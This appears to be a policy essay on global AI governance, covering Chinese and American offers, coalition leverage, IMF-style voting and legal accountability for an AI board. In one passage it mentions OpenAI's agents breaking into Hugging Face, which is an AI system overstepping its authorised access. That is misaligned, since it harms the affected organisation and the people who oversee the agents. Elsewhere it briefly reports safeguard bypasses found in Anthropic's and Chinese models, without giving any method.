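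The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in the same collection that open weights help Chinese models spread but prevent their makers from charging much, since anyone can run the same model. Chinese models could become the world's default while their developers earn too little to keep competing. Beijing's export rules could also undercut its offer. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports a Chinese institute's claim that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are available worldwide without geopolitical conditions. Three months after WAICO's founding, China proposed to require a licence for exporting the weights of its largest models, which are the ones WAICO's members would most want.

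### Other rich countries

Rich countries without a frontier developer can afford the best models but cannot count on keeping access to them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was promised a place in Project Glasswing but lost it because of the June directive. Any body that made access predictable would therefore help these countries, even if it gave them access to nothing new. They also have bargaining power, because some make equipment that chip factories need and all are valuable customers.

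Trager's plan would use both kinds of leverage, and middle powers could adopt the market part on their own. They would agree on safety rules and let a company sell its models to their citizens only if it complied. The EU already does this alone. Its AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in Europe. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, as of that month, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

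Countries would have more leverage over AI developers if they acted together. For example, a developer might have sales of $40 billion a year, half of it profit after running costs, and face safety rules that would cost it $1 billion a year. It would rather leave a country that accounts for 1% of its sales, and so $200 million of profit, than comply, but it would comply to stay in a coalition that accounts for 25%, or $5 billion of profit. The break-even point is 5% of sales. Complying once covers every member, so each additional country strengthens the coalition's threat to shut the developer out without making the rules more expensive.

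Carrying out the threat would also hurt the coalition. If its customers get benefits worth twice what they pay, a year without the model would leave them $10 billion worse off, which is double the developer's lost profit. The developer might therefore expect the coalition to give in first. The coalition is in a much stronger position if a rival offers a comparable model under the rules, because customers can then switch and lose little. Market leverage thus depends on competition among developers, and middle powers would lose most of it if a single project held the only advanced AI.

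Developers have sometimes complied with regulators and sometimes withheld their products. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month, and OpenAI restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. A year later Meta declined to release some of its new models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. OpenAI's changes cost little, and compulsory safety testing would probably cost more, so the Italian case is weak evidence that developers would accept such testing.

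Washington could also retaliate. The coalition's natural members depend on the United States for more than AI, and some have already sided with it on supply chains. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both the American declaration and the September leaders' call for mandatory testing. If the two commitments conflicted, for instance because the leaders' institution wanted to keep out an untested American model, those governments would have to decide which to honour.

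### Poorer countries

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue on moral grounds that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They compare two inventions. The Chamberlen family of barber-surgeons in London kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died in births that they could have made safer. Volvo opened its patent on the three-point seat belt in 1959, and other carmakers soon copied the design.

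One of their five arguments rests on human rights, such as the rights to health and education. They concede that AI may not yet be necessary for meeting most basic needs, and that the claim weakens once those needs are met. They also separate a right to benefit from a right to help govern the technology, so a country could receive everything they think it is owed and still have no vote. Frontier AI resembles the seat belt only in part. Volvo had no safety reason to withhold its design, because a seat belt can't be used to attack a waterworks, as frontier AI might be.

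Forms of benefit sharing differ in cost and in how easily someone can take the benefit away. The table gives the estimated cost of each form for Velmora, the invented middle-income country of 50 million people from the earlier examples. The prices are assumptions chosen to show the rough scale.

| Form | Example for Velmora | Rough cost | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Two million accounts for teachers, nurses and officials at $5 a month | $120 million a year | The developer, its government or the governing body, within hours |
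| Weights to download | A copy of an open-weight model | Almost nothing to copy, but Velmora must pay for compute | Nobody, though the developer could stop releasing new versions |
| Compute | 1,000 advanced chips at $40,000 each, in Velmora | $40 million, plus about $1.3 million a year for electricity | Suppliers could refuse replacements and updates, but the chips would keep working |
| Money | A share of the profits of an international project | $570 million a year if the project paid out $1 trillion on the terms below | The project's board, at the next payment |
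| Testing expertise | 20 specialists paid $150,000 each to train local staff | $3 million a year | The specialists could leave, and developers could refuse to show them unreleased models |

Money would give a poor country the most freedom, because it could spend the payment on clinics if it needed those more than chatbots. How much each country received would depend heavily on the formula for dividing the money. Forethought's Intelsat plan splits half of the countries' fund equally, whatever their population, so a country of 100,000 people would get about $260 million, or $2,600 a person. Velmora's small share would come to $11 a person in the example. Dividing everything by population would be fairer to individuals, but small states have votes in most international bodies and would resist it.

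Hosted accounts are the quickest benefit to deliver and the easiest to take away. They also don't help people without internet access, who number two billion according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Local compute and open weights are harder to take away, but they need reliable power and trained staff. A country with all three would be much less exposed to a repeat of June, even if its model were a year behind the frontier.

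China has promised to train 5,000 people, develop open-source models and invest in AI infrastructure for WAICO members over five years, according to Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026), a summary for candidates in Indian civil service exams. An even split among the 37 members other than China would train about 135 people per country, or 27 a year, which could staff a ministry's AI office but not a national health service. Blablová notes that Xi Jinping also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings, but she thinks WAICO mostly packages work that China was already doing with individual countries.

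WAICO's offer still has a practical advantage over Altman's forum, because a country doesn't have to pass laws or staff a regulator first. Velmora could join WAICO right away but would have to wait to join the forum. Without such conditions, though, a government that spies on its opponents would qualify for the same help as one that doesn't. Blablová also cites studies which found that users could get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones, but she thinks WAICO could push Chinese developers to test more rigorously.

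The United States has so far offered little in response to China. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a G20 ministers' statement of 2 September as the start of a better American offer. The ministers agreed on innovation-friendly policy and workforce development, but China's representatives agreed too, so the statement does little to distinguish the American offer from China's.

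Countries don't have to choose between the United States and China yet. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). It signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later and the leaders' call in September. A centre run by Astana Hub, Kazakhstan's technology park, has also joined a global network that offers developing countries technical and educational support. Competition between Washington and Beijing helps such countries as competition between developers helps customers. An agreement between the two governments on a single body might make the world safer, but it would also remove poorer countries' main source of bargaining power.

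Chinese experts have argued for a body centred on the United Nations, where poorer countries have a majority. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this case and criticises export controls as zero-sum. Its writing group was based in Beijing, and its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, companies that American controls hurt. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and here it coincides with Velmora's.

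### The leading laboratories

A licensing body could protect the leading companies even if none of its members intended to. Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they take a smaller share of a large company's revenue. A legal and testing team that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a developer earning $20 billion a year, and 20% at one earning $100 million. Investors would consider this difference when deciding whether to fund the smaller company.

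Delays would also favor established companies. While a leading laboratory waits 30 days for a test result, it can keep selling its previous model, which may still be among the best available, but a newcomer whose only product is being tested has nothing to sell. Established companies would also know the tests better, since under Hassabis's plan the laboratories would help write the early ones. If Altman's forum issued certificates, developers with a department that deals with foreign regulators would get them first. Regulatory capture can begin this way without bribes or bad faith, because the regulator learns what is normal from the established companies.

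The companies reply that the rules would restrict them first, and the evidence so far supports them. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the $100 million company in the example would fall below Anthropic's revenue threshold. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build its successors would most slow whoever has the strongest model, giving rivals time to catch up. The June suspension also affected Anthropic rather than a start-up.

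The argument that thresholds spare small companies will get weaker if the thresholds stay fixed while AI gets cheaper to build. The largest Chinese training runs already exceed the computing threshold in Anthropic's proposal. A small company that grew past the revenue limit would have to pay the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. The leading companies' interests also differ, because a pause would hurt the company in first place more than the one in third. Each would therefore prefer a rule that takes effect when its own position is strongest. If a law adjusted the threshold each year and charged companies for tests in proportion to revenue, it would protect incumbents much less than a flat fee would.

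On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If rivals agree to release fewer improvements, customers pay the same for a worse product.

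American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, which creates a legal difficulty for the subscribers. Courts usually require more than similar behaviour or statements to prove that competitors agreed. Companies may also ask the government for a law even if it would hurt their rivals, because courts treat such requests as protected petitioning. Amodei can therefore urge Congress to slow everyone down, but he could violate antitrust law if he privately arranged the same slowdown with Altman and Hassabis.

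This distinction gives the laboratories a reason to want a public body, which could order a delay that they cannot agree on among themselves without legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice, since it could let companies share information about a dangerous flaw without letting them agree on release dates.

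### Smaller companies and open-weight developers

Most small AI companies, such as the Velmoran firm that sells appointment software, build products on frontier models that other companies train. They need to keep using those models at a fair price. A testing body would barely affect them except through delays. A body that certifies countries could ruin them because of their government's failures, and a monopoly could set the price they pay for access.

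Developers of open-weight models have more to lose from testing than developers of closed models. A closed developer that fails a test can add a filter and try again, and it can quickly change the service if a flaw appears after launch. An open-weight developer has to fix any flaws before release, and testers would have to judge its model by what it could do without safeguards. Strict testers could therefore approve a closed model and refuse an open one with identical abilities, for a sound safety reason.

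The refusal would still remove competition that benefits customers. García Herrero notes that Chinese open models have come close to frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. A buyer who can run a free model can switch to it if a supplier raises prices. Exempting models some distance behind the frontier would keep most of this competition. The size of the exemption would matter more than the principle, since the abilities that officials feared in 2026 will be ordinary in models a few years later.

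Restriction would sometimes help open-weight developers. If Altman's forum refused Velmora, the hospital could download a Chinese model and keep checking prescriptions. Any country that an American-led body turned away could become a customer of a developer outside it, and WAICO, which supports open-source work, would be ready to help install the model. A body that covered only closed American models might therefore move users to systems that nobody monitors. But open-weight developers would benefit only while their own governments allowed exports, and China's October draft puts that in doubt.

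### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that people don't want to leave these decisions to the companies, but they disagree about which government should make them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States, and 27% trusted China.

These results are a problem for both an American-led forum and one led from Shanghai, since in a typical country most people trust neither the United States nor China. They don't prove that people would prefer a global body, because Pew asked about regulation by particular governments, and did so before the June suspension. Someone who trusts the EU to protect privacy may not want it to decide who gets a frontier model.

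In a 2025 Gallup poll, Americans favored safety rules by 80% to 9%, even if the rules slowed progress, and about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems. These views fit a testing body with an independent majority better than one run by the laboratories. But respondents did not have to give anything up, and they might answer differently after a rule took away a model they used every day, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

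### Gains and losses under each kind of body

| Group | Body that trades access for compliance | Body that tests models before release | One body with the only advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The leading country gains influence and steadier exports but must justify exclusions. The other may lose markets. | The host sees new models early. The other's developers must submit to a rival's testers or give up its market. | The host gains the most power. A country left outside faces a rival it cannot match. |
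| Other rich countries | They gain predictable access, and can bargain with their markets and chip equipment. They remain exposed to the leading country's decisions. | They get safer products and may contribute testers. They wait on a foreign body's decision. | Founders gain shares and votes but lose the choice of supplier that gave them leverage. |
| Poorer countries | They gain access and help if they can afford a regulator. Otherwise hospitals and firms lose services. | They gain protection from dangerous releases at little cost, but no new access. | They may get cheap restricted use or a share of profits, with almost no vote and no second supplier. |
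| Leading laboratories | Certificates protect their foreign sales. They lose customers in excluded countries. | They gain public trust and some protection from newcomers. They risk delay and refusal. | Those that win the contract gain a great deal. The others lose their frontier business. |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Those outside the body gain customers it turns away. Those in uncertified countries lose export sales. | Exempt developers gain an advantage over the leaders. Open-weight developers near the frontier may be unable to release. | They may build on the project's models but cannot train a rival. |

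## Who would sit on the board, and to whom would it answer?

The hospital in Velmora could lose its AI model through a vote in which Velmora took no part. How a governing board allocated its seats and counted its votes would therefore matter to the hospital about as much as the safety rules. So would the hospital's chance of getting a wrong decision reversed. People harmed by existing international organisations have seldom had a good chance of that.

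### How to share out the seats

The simplest rule gives every state one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, so Velmora would count for as much as the United States. The 97 least populous of the UN's 193 members would form a majority with only about 3% of the world's people, and none of them builds frontier models. The countries that do would have little reason to obey such a majority. The General Assembly mostly avoids this problem by making recommendations rather than binding rules.

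The UN Security Council has 15 members and needs nine votes to act, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. On an AI board, the United States and China would be the obvious candidates for a veto, and both would be more likely to join if the board could not overrule them. Either country could then stop the board from refusing its own models, or those of anyone it chose to protect.

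Other organisations weight votes by contribution, as companies do with shareholders. Rich countries are more willing to pay for a body they can steer, and poorer ones may get help that nobody would otherwise fund. Forethought's proposed AGI project would weight votes this way. Most of the nuclear agency's board is elected, but the most technically advanced states keep their seats.

A board can also consist of experts who vote as individuals and take no instructions from governments, like the scientists Hassabis wants in the majority on the board he proposes. They would understand the test results better than diplomats would. But test results don't determine how much risk is worth taking so that a hospital can check prescriptions faster. Somebody also still has to appoint the experts.

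### The IMF's rule on an AI board

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, has the best-known system of weighted votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States holds 16.49% of the votes, and major policy decisions need 85%. The United States can therefore block such a decision even if all 190 other members vote for it, as can any country or group with more than 15%. Most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan, need only 50%, so the United States cannot block those alone. Its share was still roughly 16% in October 2026, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*.

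The IMF splits 5.502% of all votes equally among its members, then gives each member one more vote for every 100,000 SDR (the fund's unit of account) it has committed. In 2012 the Pacific state of Tuvalu had 755 votes, about 737 of them from the equal split, while the United States had 421,961.

Suppose 100 countries set up an AI board along the same lines, with 10,000 votes. They split 500 votes equally, five each, and divide the other 9,500 in proportion to what each country pays into the budget.

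| Member | Share of the budget | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 2,855 | 28.55% |
| China | 15% | 1,430 | 14.30% |
| Japan | 8% | 765 | 7.65% |
| Germany | 7% | 670 | 6.70% |
| Britain | 5% | 480 | 4.80% |
| France | 5% | 480 | 4.80% |
| Velmora | 0.2% | 24 | 0.24% |
| The other 93 members together | 29.8% | 3,296 | 32.96% |

A proposal to change the list of dangerous abilities needs 85% of the vote. The United States can block it alone, because the other countries have only 71.45%. China alone cannot quite block it, because the others have 85.70%, but China and three allies of Velmora's size could, because they would together have 15.02%. Whether to refuse the hospital its model is an everyday question that needs more than 50%. The United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France together have 52.50%, so five of the 100 countries could decide it.

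The power of a veto depends on what happens if the board doesn't reach a decision. If a company may launch a new model unless 85% of the votes are against it, Washington can protect every American model. If the launch needs 85% in favour, Washington can keep any foreign model off the members' markets. The founders would have to settle this default before the voting shares meant anything, but they might leave it to their lawyers.

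A double majority would help Velmora more than a few extra votes would. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, uses one when its council has to vote. A decision then needs support from 60% of participants and from the donors of 60% of contributions. If the AI board required a simple majority of both votes and members, the five rich allies would need 46 other countries to join them in refusing the hospital. They could still pay for the board and block changes.

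The founders' shares might also last a long time. China's part of the world economy grew from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Yet it holds only around 6% of the World Bank, less than half of what the bank's formula suggests, as The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* reported in October. The IMF's members agreed in 2023 to raise the core contributions on which their votes are based, but this leaves every country's share of the votes unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Even that change still awaited the US Congress in October 2026, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026).

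Frustration with its share of votes at the IMF and World Bank was one reason China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It holds 26.4% of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 75%, so it has the same kind of veto it objected to the United States having. An AI board that fixed its voting shares by the chips and models countries had in 2026 would risk a similar split. The obvious precaution would be to revise the shares automatically every few years, with no member able to veto the change. But the countries that stood to lose votes would have to agree to this at the start, when they had the most bargaining power.

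The United States also has influence over the IMF beyond its formal votes, and can use it without invoking the 85% rule. GZERO Media reports that under American pressure the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender. The IMF also appointed the Treasury Secretary's former chief of staff to its second-highest post, and reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised President Trump's tariffs.

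### Who chooses the experts

Putting experts on the board would shift these quarrels to the appointments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes "composition drift" at FINRA, the industry-funded body on which Hassabis modelled his plan. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but they can stop acting as a public majority as their own conflicts of interest shift. The council adds that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, as a test of a frontier model might. Experts on an AI board would therefore need security clearances, which governments grant and can refuse. A nominally independent majority could end up consisting of people acceptable to a few intelligence services.

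Rules on past employment offer some protection. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, compared two sets of European rules. The EU's medicines agency bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the preceding three years, and its rule also covers consultancy. The criteria for independent AI experts cover only the preceding 12 months. Three years is a long time in AI, and a bar of that length might exclude most people who have ever trained a large model. The medicines agency has far more retired specialists to choose from. A board might do better to let recent industry employees give evidence but not vote.

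OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the body is modeled on FINRA but has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission overseeing it. Responsibilities within government also overlap. Days after the September accord, Trump put Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, on a new Super Intelligence Force that manages relations with the frontier companies, although the commission was already investigating several of them.

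### A blacklist without a hearing

The closest precedent for an international committee refusing access comes from counter-terrorism. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people suspected of links with Osama bin Laden, which meant every state had to freeze his money. The Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in Sweden, went on the list the following month. Neither had a hearing, and Statewatch (2012), a civil liberties group, notes that the Council of the EU never disclosed to them the evidence for their listing.

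They could not sue the Security Council, so they challenged the EU regulation that froze their money in Europe. A lower court dismissed the case in 2005, largely because it doubted that European judges could review the Security Council's decisions. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It reviewed the EU's own law, not the UN's list, and found that the rights to be heard and to effective judicial review were "patently not respected".

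Although Kadi won, the judges left the freeze on his assets in place for three months so that the EU could fix its procedure. The European Commission then sent him a summary of reasons and kept him on the list, so he had to sue again. But governments now faced the prospect that European courts would strike down more listings, and in December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal.

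The ombudsperson gathers information from states, talks to the listed person and writes a report for the committee. At first the committee removed someone only if all 15 members agreed, so any one of them could block the correction of a mistake. Since 2011, a person whose removal the ombudsperson recommends comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members vote to keep the name, or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he went on it.

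In 2013 the European court ruled in his second case that an authority must support at least one of its reasons with solid facts. If the authority cannot safely show the evidence to the person concerned, it can show it to the judges. If it withholds the evidence from them too, they decide on what they have, so a government that keeps all its evidence secret risks losing.

An AI board could copy both ideas. It could give the hospital in Velmora a summary of why it was refusing the country, let an independent reviewer see the rest, and restore access after 60 days unless the members voted again to refuse it. The first ombudsperson had to persuade governments one at a time to share classified material, so an AI board's founding treaty should require members to share it. The UN ombudsperson covers only the list of people linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State, which leaves people on other UN sanctions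 lists without one.

Kadi owned money in Europe, and the law protects property that someone already has, but a hospital that has never had a frontier model loses nothing that a court would easily recognise. A customer cut off mid-contract is in a better position. The American legal technology company Legion sued over the June directive and argues, as Rasser recounts, that no statute gave the Commerce Department this power. Its argument gains support from a law professor's point in the *Harvard Law Review* that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on American servers. But the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so the hospital would have to rely on a statute, on an American partner such as its supplier, or on its own government.

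### Why suing the board itself would probably fail

Kadi challenged a European regulation because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits. Without immunity, a judge in any member state could overrule the whole membership, and a host government could use its own courts to pressure the staff. But immunity also prevents people the organisation has harmed from suing it.

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream of a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers whose sewage had reached a river. It killed about 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. Some 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. The UN declared the claims "not receivable" in 2013, saying that hearing them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. The victims then sued in New York. Under a 1946 convention the UN is immune from all legal process unless it waives that immunity, but it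 must also provide some way of settling private claims. The victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide one. An appeals court rejected this in 2016, holding that the UN is immune even if it does not meet that obligation. That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's response and proposed a $400 million aid package, but governments funded only a small part of it.

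The plaintiffs in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* did better at first. The corporation, a part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal power station in Gujarat, in western India. Farmers and fishermen sued in Washington, saying the plant had ruined their water and their catch. An American law of 1945 gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but Congress later allowed lawsuits over foreign governments' commercial activities. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to one, that this exception also applies to organisations covered by the 1945 law. The villagers still lost, because the lower courts found that their case rested mainly on events in India, and such a suit needs a strong enough connection with the United States.

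An AI board headquartered in Washington might fall under either case. If its founding treaty gave it the UN's immunity, the hospital could not sue it there. If it relied on the 1945 law, a lot would depend on whether the board acted as a regulator or a seller. Refusing to certify Velmora looks like something only a public authority does, and would probably stay immune. Cancelling the hospital's paid subscription looks more like business, so the subsidised accounts of a benefit-sharing body might be easier to sue over than a ban. The 1945 law also lets the US president withdraw or limit an organisation's immunity, which would give the host country more leverage over the board.

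A forum created by a summit declaration, as Trager proposes, might have no legal existence apart from its members. The hospital would then have to sue whichever government acted on the forum's list. Kadi won his case this way, although suing the forum directly might seem better.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights treated the existence of a reasonable alternative, such as an independent tribunal inside the organisation, as an important reason for letting the organisation's immunity stand. The court has not made this a strict condition, and in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of victims of the Srebrenica massacre, who had no alternative. To reconcile immunity with a remedy, the founders of an AI board could make it a strict condition, with a clause under which immunity applies only while a working appeals tribunal exists.

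### Seven ways to hold a board to account

Courts are only one means of control. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, lists seven. They define accountability as some people having the right to judge whether others have met a set of standards, and to penalize them if they have not. This requires agreed standards, enough information to judge by, and a penalty that hurts. The table applies the seven means to an AI board that keeps much of its evidence secret.

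| Mechanism | Who uses it | How it would work on a secretive AI board |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | The head could dismiss an official who favoured a company, but nobody inside could dismiss the head |
| Supervisory | Member states or another body above it | It would work if member states' delegates could see the secret files |
| Fiscal | Those who pay | Secrecy would matter little, because funders can withhold money without proving a case, but only large contributors count |
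| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Judges would need the evidence, and immunity might stop the case |
| Market | Customers and investors | It would be weak, because companies in member states must obey whatever they think of the board |
| Peer | Similar organisations | National testing institutes could repeat the tests if developers gave them the models |
| Public reputational | The press and the public | It would depend entirely on what the board published |

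Grant and Keohane also distinguish two views of who has the right to judge those in power. In the first, they answer to whoever delegated the power, so an AI board would answer to the governments that set it up. In the second, they answer to the people they affect. An American-led forum could meet the first standard very well, with annual reports, audits and a vote for every founder, without being accountable to patients in Velmora. The first kind of accountability offers less protection when more of a body's penalties fall on outsiders.

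Even accountability through national governments can be weak. The US Congress can pass laws that tell American representatives at the IMF how to argue and vote, and the Senate confirms them. But the Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that no confirmed official held any of the American posts at the IMF or the World Bank, and that Treasury civil servants were standing in. A voter who disliked an AI board's decision would be several steps removed from anyone she could vote out, and some of the posts in between might have no confirmed official.

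Of the three requirements, information is the most likely to fail. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report about the break-in. They worked unpaid and without all the relevant files, and OpenAI gave them $400,000 in credits for its models. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who gives these details in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), said that nobody outside yet knew how deep the break-in went. If the best-qualified outsiders could not find that out about a company, a journalist would have little chance of getting similar information about a board that held classified files.

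### When a board deserves obedience

Accountability is one part of a larger question, which is when people have good reason to obey a body even if they think a particular decision is wrong. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane take it up in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to make rules and try to secure compliance. They think that the consent of states cannot be enough, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states often sign because refusing would cost too much. Worldwide democracy would be a better basis, but nobody knows how to run it. So they offer a standard between the two. The institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, and it should meet three further conditions:

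- It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- It does more good than the alternatives that are really available.
- It follows its own rules and pursues its stated aims.

Outsiders must also be able to check all this and debate whether the standards of accountability are right. Buchanan and Keohane hold that the information has to reach people who can interpret it and act on it, so putting documents on a website isn't enough.

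The invented AI board would pass some of these tests more easily than others. It should be easy to do more good than the status quo, under which the Commerce Department switched off two models with a letter that gave no specifics. Consent is harder. Velmora's parliament might vote freely to join, but if countries outside the board get no frontier models, it has little more choice than a household with only one electricity supplier. The founders could give members more choice by letting them leave with a year's notice and keep the services they already had.

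A board with powerful members is most likely to fail by breaking its own rules. If it refused to certify Velmora for having no incident-reporting law but certified a founding member that also had none, it would lose its claim to be obeyed, whatever its safety record.

Secrecy is the most direct threat to outside oversight of the board, but much less has to be secret than governments tend to claim. A board could keep its hacking tests secret and still publish its rules, its votes and the general reason for each refusal. It could also show the evidence to reviewers with security clearance whom it did not appoint, and release most files after a few years.

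Publishing simple totals would help too. Suppose the board reported that it had refused 3 of 60 applications from its founders' companies and 12 of 40 from everyone else. Outsiders would see refusal rates of 5% and 30% without learning anything about any model. The difference might have an innocent cause, such as weaker security among the other applicants, but the board would have to explain it.

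### Rasser's safeguards against capture

The most detailed recent list of protections comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In July 2026, Rasser proposed a US agency, not an international board. He expected the objection that companies or politicians would capture it, and answered that the June suspension was itself an example of capture. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the government acted behind closed doors on a claim that nobody independent had checked. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a rival, so its motives are hard to read, but Rasser's argument doesn't depend on them.

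He would write these protections into the law:

- Leaders serve fixed terms that end at different times, so that no president can replace them all at once.
- The agency publishes unclassified findings for every decision.
- Staff follow rules on conflicts of interest and wait before moving to or from industry.
- Several accredited evaluators compete, so that none becomes indispensable.
- Congress pays for the agency, with no fees from industry.
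- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews it, and it closes unless Congress renews it.

The burden of proof would stay with the government. An urgent threat would start a 72-hour review of one specific claim against test results the agency already held. The agency could then issue a temporary order, but an independent evaluator would have to confirm the finding, and the agency would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review the result. The remedy would also have to fit the danger. A narrow weakness would call for a software patch and monitoring, and an acute threat would call for a classified review and emergency order, the only end of the range that officials used in June.

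The lapse rule is the best idea in the plan, and would transfer easily to an international board. Like the UN ombudsperson's 60-day deadline, it gives the authority a reason not to delay. The other parts of the plan would need substitutes. Compulsory contributions from members could replace money from Congress, and the founding treaty could expire unless members renewed it. The courts are harder to replace, given the immunity cases, and a tribunal would have to do their work.

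Some of the safeguards also have drawbacks that Rasser doesn't discuss. Public money avoids dependence on industry, but it lets whoever controls the budget underfund the agency. The US testing centre, CAISI, has had about $30 million since 2024, by his account, and roughly 30 staff, while more generous plans would provide $84 million to $100 million a year. On an international board, the largest contributors could threaten to withhold money, so the board would be financially accountable to only a few members. A renewal date would also give anyone who wants to close the body a chance to do so. And evaluators who compete for developers' business may be lenient to win it, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. If the board assigned an evaluator to each model, developers could not shop around.

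Rasser expects the United States and its allies to accept each other's reviews, because a process that courts can review would be more predictable than what allies have now. It would be more predictable, but his safeguards mostly protect developers and American customers. The hospital in Velmora would get only a written explanation addressed to someone else.

### A global citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, starts with the people such plans leave out. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and belongs to no laboratory or government. Such an assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

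Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI developers to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their places, but each might leave to catch a hare. Every hunter would rather share the stag, which would feed them all for days, and settles for a hare only when he stops trusting the others. In the same way, Landemore and Tang think laboratories and governments would choose a slower, safer race if they believed the rest would too. Each would therefore need proof, from a source that all of them trust, that its rivals were keeping to the slower pace. A rival government would not trust evaluators whom the companies hire and who judge by the companies' own thresholds, but it might trust an assembly with no stake in winning.

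The comparison to a stag hunt holds only if each government would rather cooperate than race. A government that expected decisive power from being first would prefer to race, even if it were assured that the others would cooperate.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, proposes a three-stage process. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should be for and what it should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Second, people would discuss the draft with each other online. Third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. Courts could not enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate every day but are still embarrassed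 to be caught violating. She thinks countries that refused could also lose access to joint research and favourable chip supplies, though only governments could impose that.

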